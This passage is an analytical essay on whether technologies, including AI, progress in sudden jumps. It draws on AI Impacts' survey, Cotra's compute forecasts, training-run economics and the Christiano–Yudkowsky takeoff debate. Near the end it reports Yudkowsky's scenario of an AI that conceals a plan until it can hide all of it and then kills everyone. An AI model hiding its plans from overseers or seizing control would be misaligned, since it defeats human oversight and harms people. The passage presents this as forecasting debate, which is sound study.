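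### A list nobody chose for its jumps

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of technology histories, which its editors had presumably not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each technology and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He judged the jump to be big for 12 technologies, or 24% of the total.

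Sempere guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test if someone gathered the data. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of trends in the survey. Among the technologies with a big jump, leaving out printing, the first jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. From this he estimated that a technology that will jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year.

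A reply from someone on the AI Impacts side pointed out that the two percentages measure different things. The 32% is a share of candidates that had already passed some screening, while Sempere started with technologies in general. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his 50 technologies. He had judged that seven of those eight plausibly had a big jump, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

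This suggests that Sempere's judgements were generous, and some of his cases would not count as jumps here. He included the petroleum industry because it grew rapidly from about 1850, but growth in a product's use is weak evidence that the product suddenly got better. He also included aviation because of the Wright brothers' first flights, although their aircraft was no faster than an ocean liner. However, his method can include technologies without good numerical data, which the survey had to leave out. A figure of around 10% for large, clear jumps over a technology's whole history seems reasonable, but it rests on one person's reading of 50 encyclopaedia articles.

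### Faster progress after a new method

By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends in the survey had at least one sharp change of pace, while 20 had at least one jump. In 14 of the 20 trends with jumps, a sharp change coincided with a jump, so a forecaster who sees a jump has good reason to expect fast progress to continue. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

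Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed the same thing in major inventions. The table combines his figures with others from the survey.

| Trend | New method | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest artificial light | Laser | Doubled every 10 years | Doubled every 6 months |
| Telecommunications (capacity × distance) | Optical fibre | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years |
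| Books produced in western Europe | Printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |
| Speed across the Atlantic | Steam, after sail | Doubled in about 300 years | Doubled in about 50 years |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, a jet aircraft | Rose by 16 mph a year | Rose by 129 mph a year |

The pace of progress changed even more for explosives. The energy in a kilogram of conventional explosive rose by 20% in the century before 1945, a rate that would double it in about 380 years. By 1960, some nuclear weapons released a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the first one, so the figure had doubled every year and a half.

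These comparisons depend on the periods chosen. Korzekwa's ten-year doubling time for light is an average from 1800 to 1945, but brightness hardly changed for most of that time and then rose sharply. The Manhattan Project developed a way to make flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas, and these were about 45 times as intense as the brightest earlier source. Progress had therefore sped up well before the first laser in 1960. Korzekwa quite often found that lesser-known advances had come shortly before the famous one, which made it look much less like a jump.

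The pattern also has exceptions, such as computer hardware, which has improved very steadily even as engineers replaced one technology with another. Korzekwa thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he described was mostly wrong, and he noted that most of his examples had started as candidates for jumps.

### Poor first versions

Korzekwa also finds that the first version of a new technology usually has little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

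His explanation is that people who want to be first improve the one quality they need and neglect the rest. The team that adapted a bomber to fly the Atlantic gave up its ability to carry bombs for more range. A first version like this can set a record without being worth buying. The neglected qualities are then easy to improve, so progress is fast for a while. This would produce a jump in some feature followed by rapid improvement, with ordinary buyers joining in as the technology becomes worth its price, as one would expect from falling costs.

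The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. He thought its builders would have tested something cruder first if they had had more time and material. When a reader objected that scarce material made a weaker bomb pointless, Korzekwa replied that the cruder device would have been larger and heavier, not weaker. He compared the bomb with the laser, whose advantage over other light sources was at least as great in principle. The first laser could be useless because trying again was cheap. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was so expensive that the designers had a strong reason to make it work the first time.

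If Korzekwa is right, the cost of an attempt affects how suddenly a technology becomes valuable. Inventors who can afford many attempts will show people their bad early versions, but if each attempt is very expensive, the first one anybody sees may already be good.

The same reader objected, more convincingly, that nobody can say for certain which version was the first. People built steam-powered devices in antiquity, and Thomas Savery made a nearly useless steam pump before Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful engine. A historian who goes back far enough will always find a poor first version. The pattern is more informative for inventions with a clear beginning, such as the laser.

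### The superconductors of 1986 to 1988

In 1911 mercury became the first known superconductor, losing its electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Over the next six decades researchers slowly raised the record temperature for superconductivity to about 23 kelvin. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

Most of the search for better superconductors had been among metals and alloys. In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned to oxides instead, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. This was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace judged that the discovery was surprising mostly because of the kind of material. Other researchers immediately tried similar compounds. One reached 93 kelvin in 1987, another soon reached 105, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

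The record of 93 kelvin mattered to users because it was above nitrogen's boiling point of 77 kelvin, and liquid nitrogen is a much cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. But falling costs don't explain the timing. There is no sign that anyone had considered these ceramics earlier and found them too expensive. They look more like a late discovery, in which researchers left a whole family of materials unexamined for decades and then found its best members within a couple of years.

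### Is the jump or the faster method more basic?

Grace thought that superconductors were a striking case of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a jump. But a faster pace can itself look like a jump when records are sparse, as in the earlier example of two competing methods. If nothing but the pace has changed, the next record will show

apparent jump in years = (years since the last record) × (new pace ÷ old pace − 1)

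With yearly records, a change of pace passes the ten-year threshold if the new pace is at least eleven times the old one, since each year then brings ten extra years of progress at the old pace. Progress in telecommunications sped up only threefold when optical fibre arrived, so each year brought two extra years of progress, and AI Impacts found no jump. Progress in the brightness of light sped up twentyfold by Korzekwa's figures, so a single year at the new pace would look like a jump of 19 years.

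The method therefore produces some of the overlap between jumps and changes of pace. A large enough change of pace will register as a jump, and perhaps as two, because AI Impacts kept using the old rate for a second record. Grace's count of 15 trends also seems to leave out some gentler changes. It includes only one trend that sped up without a jump of ten years, but land speed and telecommunications both did.

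The 1987 superconductor was a real jump as well as a change of pace. The record temperature began rising about fourteen times as fast, so a single year at the new pace would have looked like a 13-year jump measured against the old one. But the record actually rose by 58 kelvin, which is ten years of progress even at the new pace of 5.7 kelvin a year. The atomic bomb was also both a jump and a change of pace.

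A few jumps, such as the chess rating of 2008, the *Great Eastern* and the pyramids, came without a lasting change of pace. But when a new method replaces an old one, the change of pace is usually more fundamental than the jump. The size of the jump depends on how much the new method had improved before anyone could use it, and on how often people recorded progress.

### Long pauses and short bursts

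Two studies from 2026 measure progress in much finer detail than the survey. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million listings of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached. They counted an advance whenever the record rose by more than about 26% between one year of data and the next.

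Of the 63 episodes of advance in the study, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79% of the improvement, compared with a third under steady growth. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. But the result still suggests that progress in components comes in steps.

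A trend that is smooth over decades can still be uneven from year to year, so a sudden rise need not count as a jump. For example, a capability that stands still for four years and rises by 47% in the fifth ends up about where steady growth of 8% a year would have taken it.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast which of 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used only the record's own history, and another added twenty facts about the market, including competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The added facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Even the simpler model did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 11%, roughly the share of cases that were advances. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better) was 0.0980, compared with 0.0975 for the constant forecast.

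This suggests that steps may be hard to predict from the state of a market. But the catalogues didn't include prices, quantities sold or any information about what an improvement was worth to buyers, which are what matter most in the break-even model.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI and Formula One racing. They measured time by the number of attempts instead of years. In all nine fields, most attempts fell within long stretches without a new record, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take. Records also tended to follow soon after other records.

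They explain the bursts with a simple model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or tries to improve one part of the best existing solution. When an improvement succeeds, attention moves to the next part, which may still be easy to improve, so one success often leads to several more. This is close to Korzekwa's account of why new inventions improve quickly.

Bursts make short forecasts easier but long ones harder. If records were independent, and tasks averaged 100 records each, the count for a task would typically be within 10 of that average. Yin and Wang found that the typical difference grows roughly in proportion to the average, so the effect of a lucky or unlucky start doesn't fade over time. They counted records and did not try to predict how large each one would be. At the end of 1986, a physicist who had just seen the superconducting temperature record rise from 23 to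 35 kelvin could reasonably have expected another record soon, but had little reason to expect it to reach 93 kelvin.

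## When it pays to train a large AI model, and when it pays to use one

Training a large AI model is one expensive project, and most of the money is spent before anyone knows how good the model will be. Using a model is a series of small purchases that the buyer can stop at any time. Models of project timing apply to both decisions, but different costs matter in each. For training, these are mainly chips and time, while for use they are often checking the model's work and missing its mistakes.

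### Cotra's forecast as a break-even calculation

In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated computation, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), as the main obstacle. In her model, training becomes affordable in the first year when

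FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020 ≤ largest budget × FLOP per dollar

Nobody knew how many FLOP such a model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates from it, which Epoch AI summarises. One estimate, about 10²⁸ FLOP, is based on the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. Another, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is based on the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history. She put 65% of the weight on three estimates between these two, which are for training a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain.

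She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed for training every two to three years. She also expected the largest training budget to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She estimated a 50% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2052.

Cotra's condition compares a model's cost with what buyers can pay, while the break-even rule compares it with what the model is worth. If money is the constraint on transformative AI, the first transformative model could be worth far more than it cost, like the project in the running example whose backers could raise only 25.

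Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she assumed. Measured in doublings, the error on algorithms accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so an estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP was a trillion times as much. Effective compute would grow by that factor in almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, and in under 12 years at 10.7-fold.

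Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because progress seemed easier on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Even without this adjustment, she would have underestimated the rate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which put the halving time at between six and eight months.

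Alexander thinks Cotra's estimates of the computation required have held up fairly well. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this was the hard part of the forecast and that she got it seriously wrong. John Crox's update of a related model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the objection some support. Recent figures move the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in effective compute brings the date forward to 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the estimate of the computation required by a factor of about 5,000, based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

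By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. Her main reason, given in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), was that automating AI research might be transformative by itself, which is a lower bar than automating all of science. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative.

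### How long should a training run last?

A developer that can afford a model must still decide when to start training it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, assume that the model has to be ready by a fixed date T. If the developer buys its chips at date S and runs them until T, each dollar buys

H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

units of computation, where H is the computation per year that a dollar's worth of chips provides at the outset, and g is the rate at which this improves. Waiting a little longer improves the chips at the rate g, but it uses up running time at the rate 1 ÷ (T − S). The two balance when

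T − S = 1 ÷ g

Gottbrath and colleagues' rule for waiting to buy a faster computer gives the same running time, although they fixed the size of the job and not the deadline. With chips improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it, because a developer usually has to choose its training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues put the rate for algorithms at 0.541 a year, and considered growing budgets too:

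| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with all chips bought at the start | 6.5 months |

The third case, added in May 2026, covers a developer who can spend new money on chips halfway through a training run. A growing budget alone gives this developer no reason to wait. But chips added later must use the method the run started with, so the larger the share of computing power that arrives late, the more the developer gains by starting later with a better method.

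Epoch AI updated the second case in 2025, with algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. g is then ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If spending also grows 3.5-fold a year, the equation for the third case gives a best length of a little over six months.

Training runs that are shorter or longer than the best length achieve less, though the loss is small at first. At the updated rates, a run half as long as the best one achieves 82% as much by the deadline, and a run twice as long achieves 74%, but a three-year run achieves only 17%. A developer therefore can't get far ahead by training one model for several years while its rivals train a series of short ones.

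Training runs for the leading language models have grown longer by about 40% a year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman guessed that growth would be slower, between 2.5-fold and threefold a year.

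Developers don't usually face a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many labs start runs at different times, and in any quarter the lab whose run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most computation. They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't suit firms that rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity. Those firms should wait longer and then use many more chips for a short time.

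*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the model against actual training runs. According to a reply to the paper, developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but a limit of about a year should still roughly hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Edelman also emphasises the time needed to turn a trained model into a product, and she thought three to six months of training was reasonable. The commercial reasons for short runs would remain even if progress in chips and algorithms slowed.

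### Computing power that waits for a better algorithm

Some people expect a sudden leap in AI because computing power could accumulate for years before anyone finds the right algorithm. A powerful system would then be affordable immediately. This scenario, usually called a hardware overhang, involves the same kind of late discovery described for the atomic bomb.

Cheaper chips alone would produce only a modest jump. If the performance that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, an algorithm discovered ten years after it would have broken even is worth about 20 times the cost of running it. At the recent pace of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows 20-fold in about 15 months.

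Unspent money once made a larger jump in training spending possible. In 2020 Cotra estimated that the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million, while the largest technology companies each held around $100 billion in cash. A discovery that made a vastly larger model worth training could have raised spending a thousandfold. A commenter on her 2022 update pointed out that spending could still rise quickly because it was starting low.

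Spending on AI now has much less room to grow than it once did. The five largest American builders of AI data centres expected to spend about $755 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Some of this is for other purposes, but the total equals 2.4% of American GDP, so it could not grow a thousandfold.

Developers could still redirect chips from other work. Edelman estimated that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Training GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI an estimated $400 million, while all its computing in 2024 cost about $7 billion. If OpenAI had put that whole budget into one run, it could have used about 17 times as much computation. Training computation usually grows fivefold a year, so this equals less than two years of growth. Diverting the chips would have been expensive because OpenAI was already using them to run experiments and serve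 customers.

Buying more chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. OpenAI's stock of computing power, worth over $15 billion, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Anyone applying a discovery made today would therefore have to rely on existing chips at first.

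Better algorithms may also be unlikely to arrive long after the computing power they need becomes available. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test, so nobody could have proved their worth on small computers and then scaled them up. If this continues, most large advances will come soon after researchers can afford the experiments. But the finding covers only advances already made, so it can't rule out an important one that people have overlooked for years.

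### What the spending implies about expected returns

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from what companies spend to calculate how productive AI would have to be for the last dollar spent to break even.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter project $1,090 billion for 2027, although no company has published a forecast for that year. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the 2022 spending only replaced old equipment, the five companies owned $620 billion of capital that year ($155 billion ÷ 0.25).

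In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. Between 2024 and 2027 the firms must build up to the new level and also replace what wears out. The required rise in productivity is

(total investment ÷ old capital + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3d)

where d is the fraction replaced each year. Investment over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives (3.95 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the answer would be 2.4.

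This multiple is evidence of what managers believe. The calculation assumes that the investment breaks even, so the result can't show whether it will. Wachter and Wachter note that managers may be caught in a bubble, as they were with optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms in a winner-take-all race may also each build for a market share that they can't all have. Even if each company plans to be the sole survivor, its spending alone implies a rise in productivity of between 2.0-fold (Amazon) and 6.1-fold (Oracle). On the other hand, firms protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justified, so the true gain would be larger than 2.7-fold.

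With no further advance, the 2.7-fold rise adds a total of about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider one or two more advances of the same size. With two, the gain is 58 points according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. These larger forecasts depend on an assumed 50% chance of another advance in each of two years, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The investment figures therefore support the 5-point forecast much better than the larger forecasts.

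Bond markets give a different signal. In standard economic models, people who expect to be much richer soon want to borrow and spend now, which raises long-term interest rates. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that Maryam Farboodi and Isaiah Andrews found that long-term bond yields consistently fell after major model releases up to September 2025. This suggests that investors lowered their expectations of AI-driven growth. But Wachter and Wachter's model predicts that yields would rise by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about AI makes safe bonds more attractive. A fall in yields does not fit that prediction well, though bond prices are an imprecise test of such a small effect.

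### Checking the work

Companies that use AI have to decide whether a person should check its output. Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* gives the example of a firm that translates books. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs $18,000. Machine translation is almost free, but checking a whole book takes a person 100 hours and costs $6,000. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, a figure that Infante calls arbitrary.

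Suppose that redoing a wrong sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch. If e is the fraction of sentences the machine gets wrong, then

cost with checking = 6,000 + 18,000e

cost without checking = 50 × 5,000 × e = 250,000e

| Sentences correct | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Hours of human work on the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,600 | $175,000 | 300 |
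| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 80% | $9,600 | $50,000 | 160 |
| 95% | $6,900 | $12,500 | 115 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |
| 99.9% | $6,018 | $250 | 0 |

At 30% accuracy, the firm does best to ignore the machine. In this version, using the machine starts to save money at 33% accuracy and saves about 17% at 50% accuracy. In Infante's own figures, savings start just above 35% accuracy and reach about 20% at 50% accuracy. Checking stops being worthwhile at about 97.4% accuracy, where checking and not checking both cost around $6,500.

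Infante describes a big discontinuity when the machine is almost perfect. Human work jumps from 108 hours to none at 97.4% accuracy, when the firm stops checking the machine's work. The firm's cost doesn't jump there, because the firm switches when checking and not checking cost the same, but it begins to fall much faster. If the error rate started at 50% and halved every year, the cost would fall by 30% in the first year and by 21%, 14% and 8% in the next three. In the fifth year the firm would stop checking and the cost would fall by 40%, then by half every year after that. Someone who had seen only the first four years would probably not expect this.

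The switch comes later where mistakes are more expensive. If each wrong sentence cost $500, the firm should keep checking until accuracy reached about 99.8%. Waymo gave demonstration drives without human intervention in 2010, but took about 15 more years to make its cars reliable enough to remove the safety driver. Until then, Infante points out, a self-driving system could only assist a driver whom the company still had to pay.

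Infante adds that real tasks vary in difficulty, translations vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, and people also make mistakes. These factors would spread the switch out over time, as different values did for the thousand machine sites.

### Fixed costs and the price of a finished task

A firm may also have to adapt an AI system to its own work before using it. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer its customers must first train it on the bank's private data. If this training costs F and the chatbot saves s on each enquiry, the bank needs more than F ÷ s enquiries to come out ahead. If F is $50,000 and s is $2, the bank breaks even at 25,000 enquiries. A bank that expects fewer is better off keeping its staff, even if the chatbot is cheaper for each enquiry.

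Paul David's threshold for buying a reaper has the same form, and firms can partly avoid theirs by sharing, as farmers did. Research by Rebekah Dix and colleagues, reported by MIT FutureTech, found that cloud computing lets firms rent computers as needed instead of buying them in advance. Firms must still pay to adapt a model to their own work, so people will keep doing some tasks even when AI would be cheaper apart from that cost.

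METR, a research organisation that tests AI on tasks of known difficulty, provides direct evidence on the cost of each task. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When recent leading models in METR's data succeed at tasks close to their time horizons, the attempt costs roughly 3% of what a person would have charged. This ratio has not risen as models have learned to do longer tasks.

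These ratios probably make AI look somewhat too cheap, because models are more likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed attempts raises the ratio for some models, but the ratio still shows no upward trend. The ratios use the market price of running a model, which may not cover the cost of training it.

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted METR's results as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI was rising quickly. To estimate this cost, he took the spending limit per task beyond which a model hardly improved and divided it by the model's time horizon. But a model also completes some tasks much longer than its time horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to cover those. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. His method therefore seems to overstate the cost of a typical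 task considerably.

A cost ratio of 3% doesn't mean that a firm saves 97%. Suppose a person would do a task for $1,000, and a model has an even chance of doing it for $30. If checking costs a third as much as doing the task, as in Infante's example, a firm that tries the model first pays on average

30 + 333 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $863

and saves 14%. A free model would bring the cost down only to $833. If a computer could check the answer for nothing, the cost would fall to $530. For tasks near a model's limit, cheaper checking and better reliability are worth much more than a lower price.

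Reliability is therefore a minimum requirement, like the range that an aeroplane needed to cross the Atlantic. When a model becomes reliable enough to do a task unchecked, it may already be about thirty times cheaper than a person. The firm's savings on that task can then grow very quickly, even if the price of using AI has stopped falling.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that extends this reasoning to all the work people do. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which developers divide between training AI and running it. More compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, while more compute for running it increases the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks. Both raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

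The gain depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit production. As a simple illustration, suppose that an economy needs every task in fixed proportions and that AI does its share for almost nothing. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 20% of tasks raises output by a quarter, automating half doubles it, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. If they leave the labour force, output doesn't rise until AI can do every task, because the number of people doing the remaining ones is unchanged. *GATE* lets users choose either of these extreme assumptions about workers, and it allows less rigid proportions between tasks.

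*GATE* also includes the cost of expanding production quickly, which spreads investment over time. It assumes a planner who chooses investment for the benefit of consumers, so it leaves out competition between developers. Its main version assumes that the planner knows how much computation each task will need. Users can add uncertainty about this, which may make investment more cautious. The list of tasks never changes, and the model treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more computing power.

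How quickly automation spreads depends largely on how much tasks differ in the computation they require. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, an increase of that size would take almost four years. A tenfold increase would take less than a year.

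## Will AI arrive gradually? The argument and the record so far

Davidson estimates that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work would exist for some time before AI able to do all of it. In 2018 Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect a period like this. Many people are trying to build very capable AI, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and would be nearly as valuable. If so, somebody will build the slightly worse version first, and the better one will be only a modest improvement.

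This is close to the break-even model, and Christiano also put it in terms of money. He argued that if it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform it. At recent rates of progress in chips and algorithms, half the money spent six months earlier buys about a quarter of the effective compute. If the later model would only just repay its cost, the earlier one is a good investment only if a quarter of the compute produces at least half the value.

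To make his claim testable, Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano's slow take-off is faster than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called slow. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom used "slow" for a take-off lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast take-off about one chance in three.

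The definition concerns the pace of growth, not the size of any single advance. Suppose each doubling of output takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If that fraction is at least a quarter, a four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling. If it is smaller, a four-year doubling may not come first, so a take-off could be fast in Christiano's sense without output ever jumping.

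### Are enough people looking?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, replied to Christiano's post almost line by line, and the two then debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He thought Christiano was assuming that everybody can see the route to advanced AI and knows it will be profitable. Yudkowsky thought the route might depend on what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, an important fact that people could discover but hardly anyone has. He pointed out that even financial markets had reacted late to covid and the American mortgage crisis, so investors in AI might also be late.

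Christiano answered that secrets are rare in large industries. The Wright brothers could find one because few people were working on powered flight and the first aeroplane was worth little. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano gave a similar answer. He wanted to measure Go programs against the money spent on them, since a large team at DeepMind had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on.

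Their disagreement led them to expect different levels of spending. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected something like trillions before AI became powerful enough to transform the world. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled this out. Spending by the largest builders of AI data centres has since moved much closer to Christiano's forecast. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) puts the 2026 figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, alone at about $205 billion.

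So the premise that many people are trying is better supported now than in 2018. But most of this money buys equipment for methods that already work, and a different approach could still be as neglected as ceramic superconductors were before 1986.

### How good is the next-best version?

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but he did not accept that it comes much earlier or has much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all, even slowly. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas, appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

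Alexander's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but only people have built spaceships. The two lineages split about seven million years ago, and complex animals have existed for about 500 million years. In what he called a very forced comparison, he scaled these times to the history of AI research, which began in 1955, and found that chimp-level and human-level AI would be about one year apart.

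Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. For most of evolutionary history, a slightly better grasp of physics would have done little to help with survival or reproduction. In the terms of the AI Impacts survey, the ability to build spaceships was a feature, and features jump more often than the things people are trying to improve. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful, so they should find any cheap change that makes a product much more useful.

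Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a brain can evidently produce many abilities at once, so a similar change might exist for AI. The human example shows that such changes are possible, but Christiano's argument depends on how hard they are to find when thousands of people are looking, which the example doesn't show.

The premise that a slightly worse version is nearly as valuable fails if value rises sharply at some threshold. AI Impacts gives an example with guns. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of guns might jump, but buyers would pay much more for a much better gun, so value for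 money would hardly change.

This works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. AI developers may not know where it is. Gwern made this point about GPT-3 in a comment that Alexander quotes. GPT-3 continued a smooth trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, but nobody could tell in advance which score would make a model useful as a product. Developers who cannot see a threshold have no reason to spend up to its full value, so whoever crosses it may pay less than it is worth.

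Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about things that matter, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does. Yudkowsky doubted that such measures would give much warning either. For example, regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology was ready. An AI that could conceal only 95% of a plan would also have good reason to do nothing, while one that could conceal all of it might act. In his main scenario, world output grows by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Falling costs have little bearing on this possibility, because the AI's choices change suddenly, rather than its abilities.

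### Horses and cars

Gwern argued that smooth progress in one method is a poor guide to the future, using horse breeding as an example. Breeders have made racehorses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century. Anyone who extended that trend to forecast transport, or who invested in buggy-whip makers, would have failed to anticipate cars and aeroplanes.

Christiano agreed that faster-improving methods often overtake slower ones, but said they usually start off worse. The earlier example of two competing methods follows this pattern. The main exceptions, in his view, are technologies with an enormous fixed cost that nobody can avoid. He thought AI would very probably replace human workers much as cars replaced horses, with many bad cars before the good ones.

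Another participant objected that a bad start could make the change more abrupt. Few people invest in a method while it is worse than the alternatives, so many easy improvements remain when investment picks up. The participant added that leaps from an unexpected direction can matter even if they are rare, because a few technologies have most of the impact.

Both objections have some merit, but the first describes faster progress rather than a jump. A new method is roughly level with the old one when it first becomes competitive, even if new money then makes it improve much faster. That faster improvement could still hurt people who had invested in the old method.

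### Is AI a special case?

AI Impacts reviewed arguments about whether AI is more likely than other technologies to progress in jumps. Three of the arguments concern what a first system would cost and when it would be worth building.

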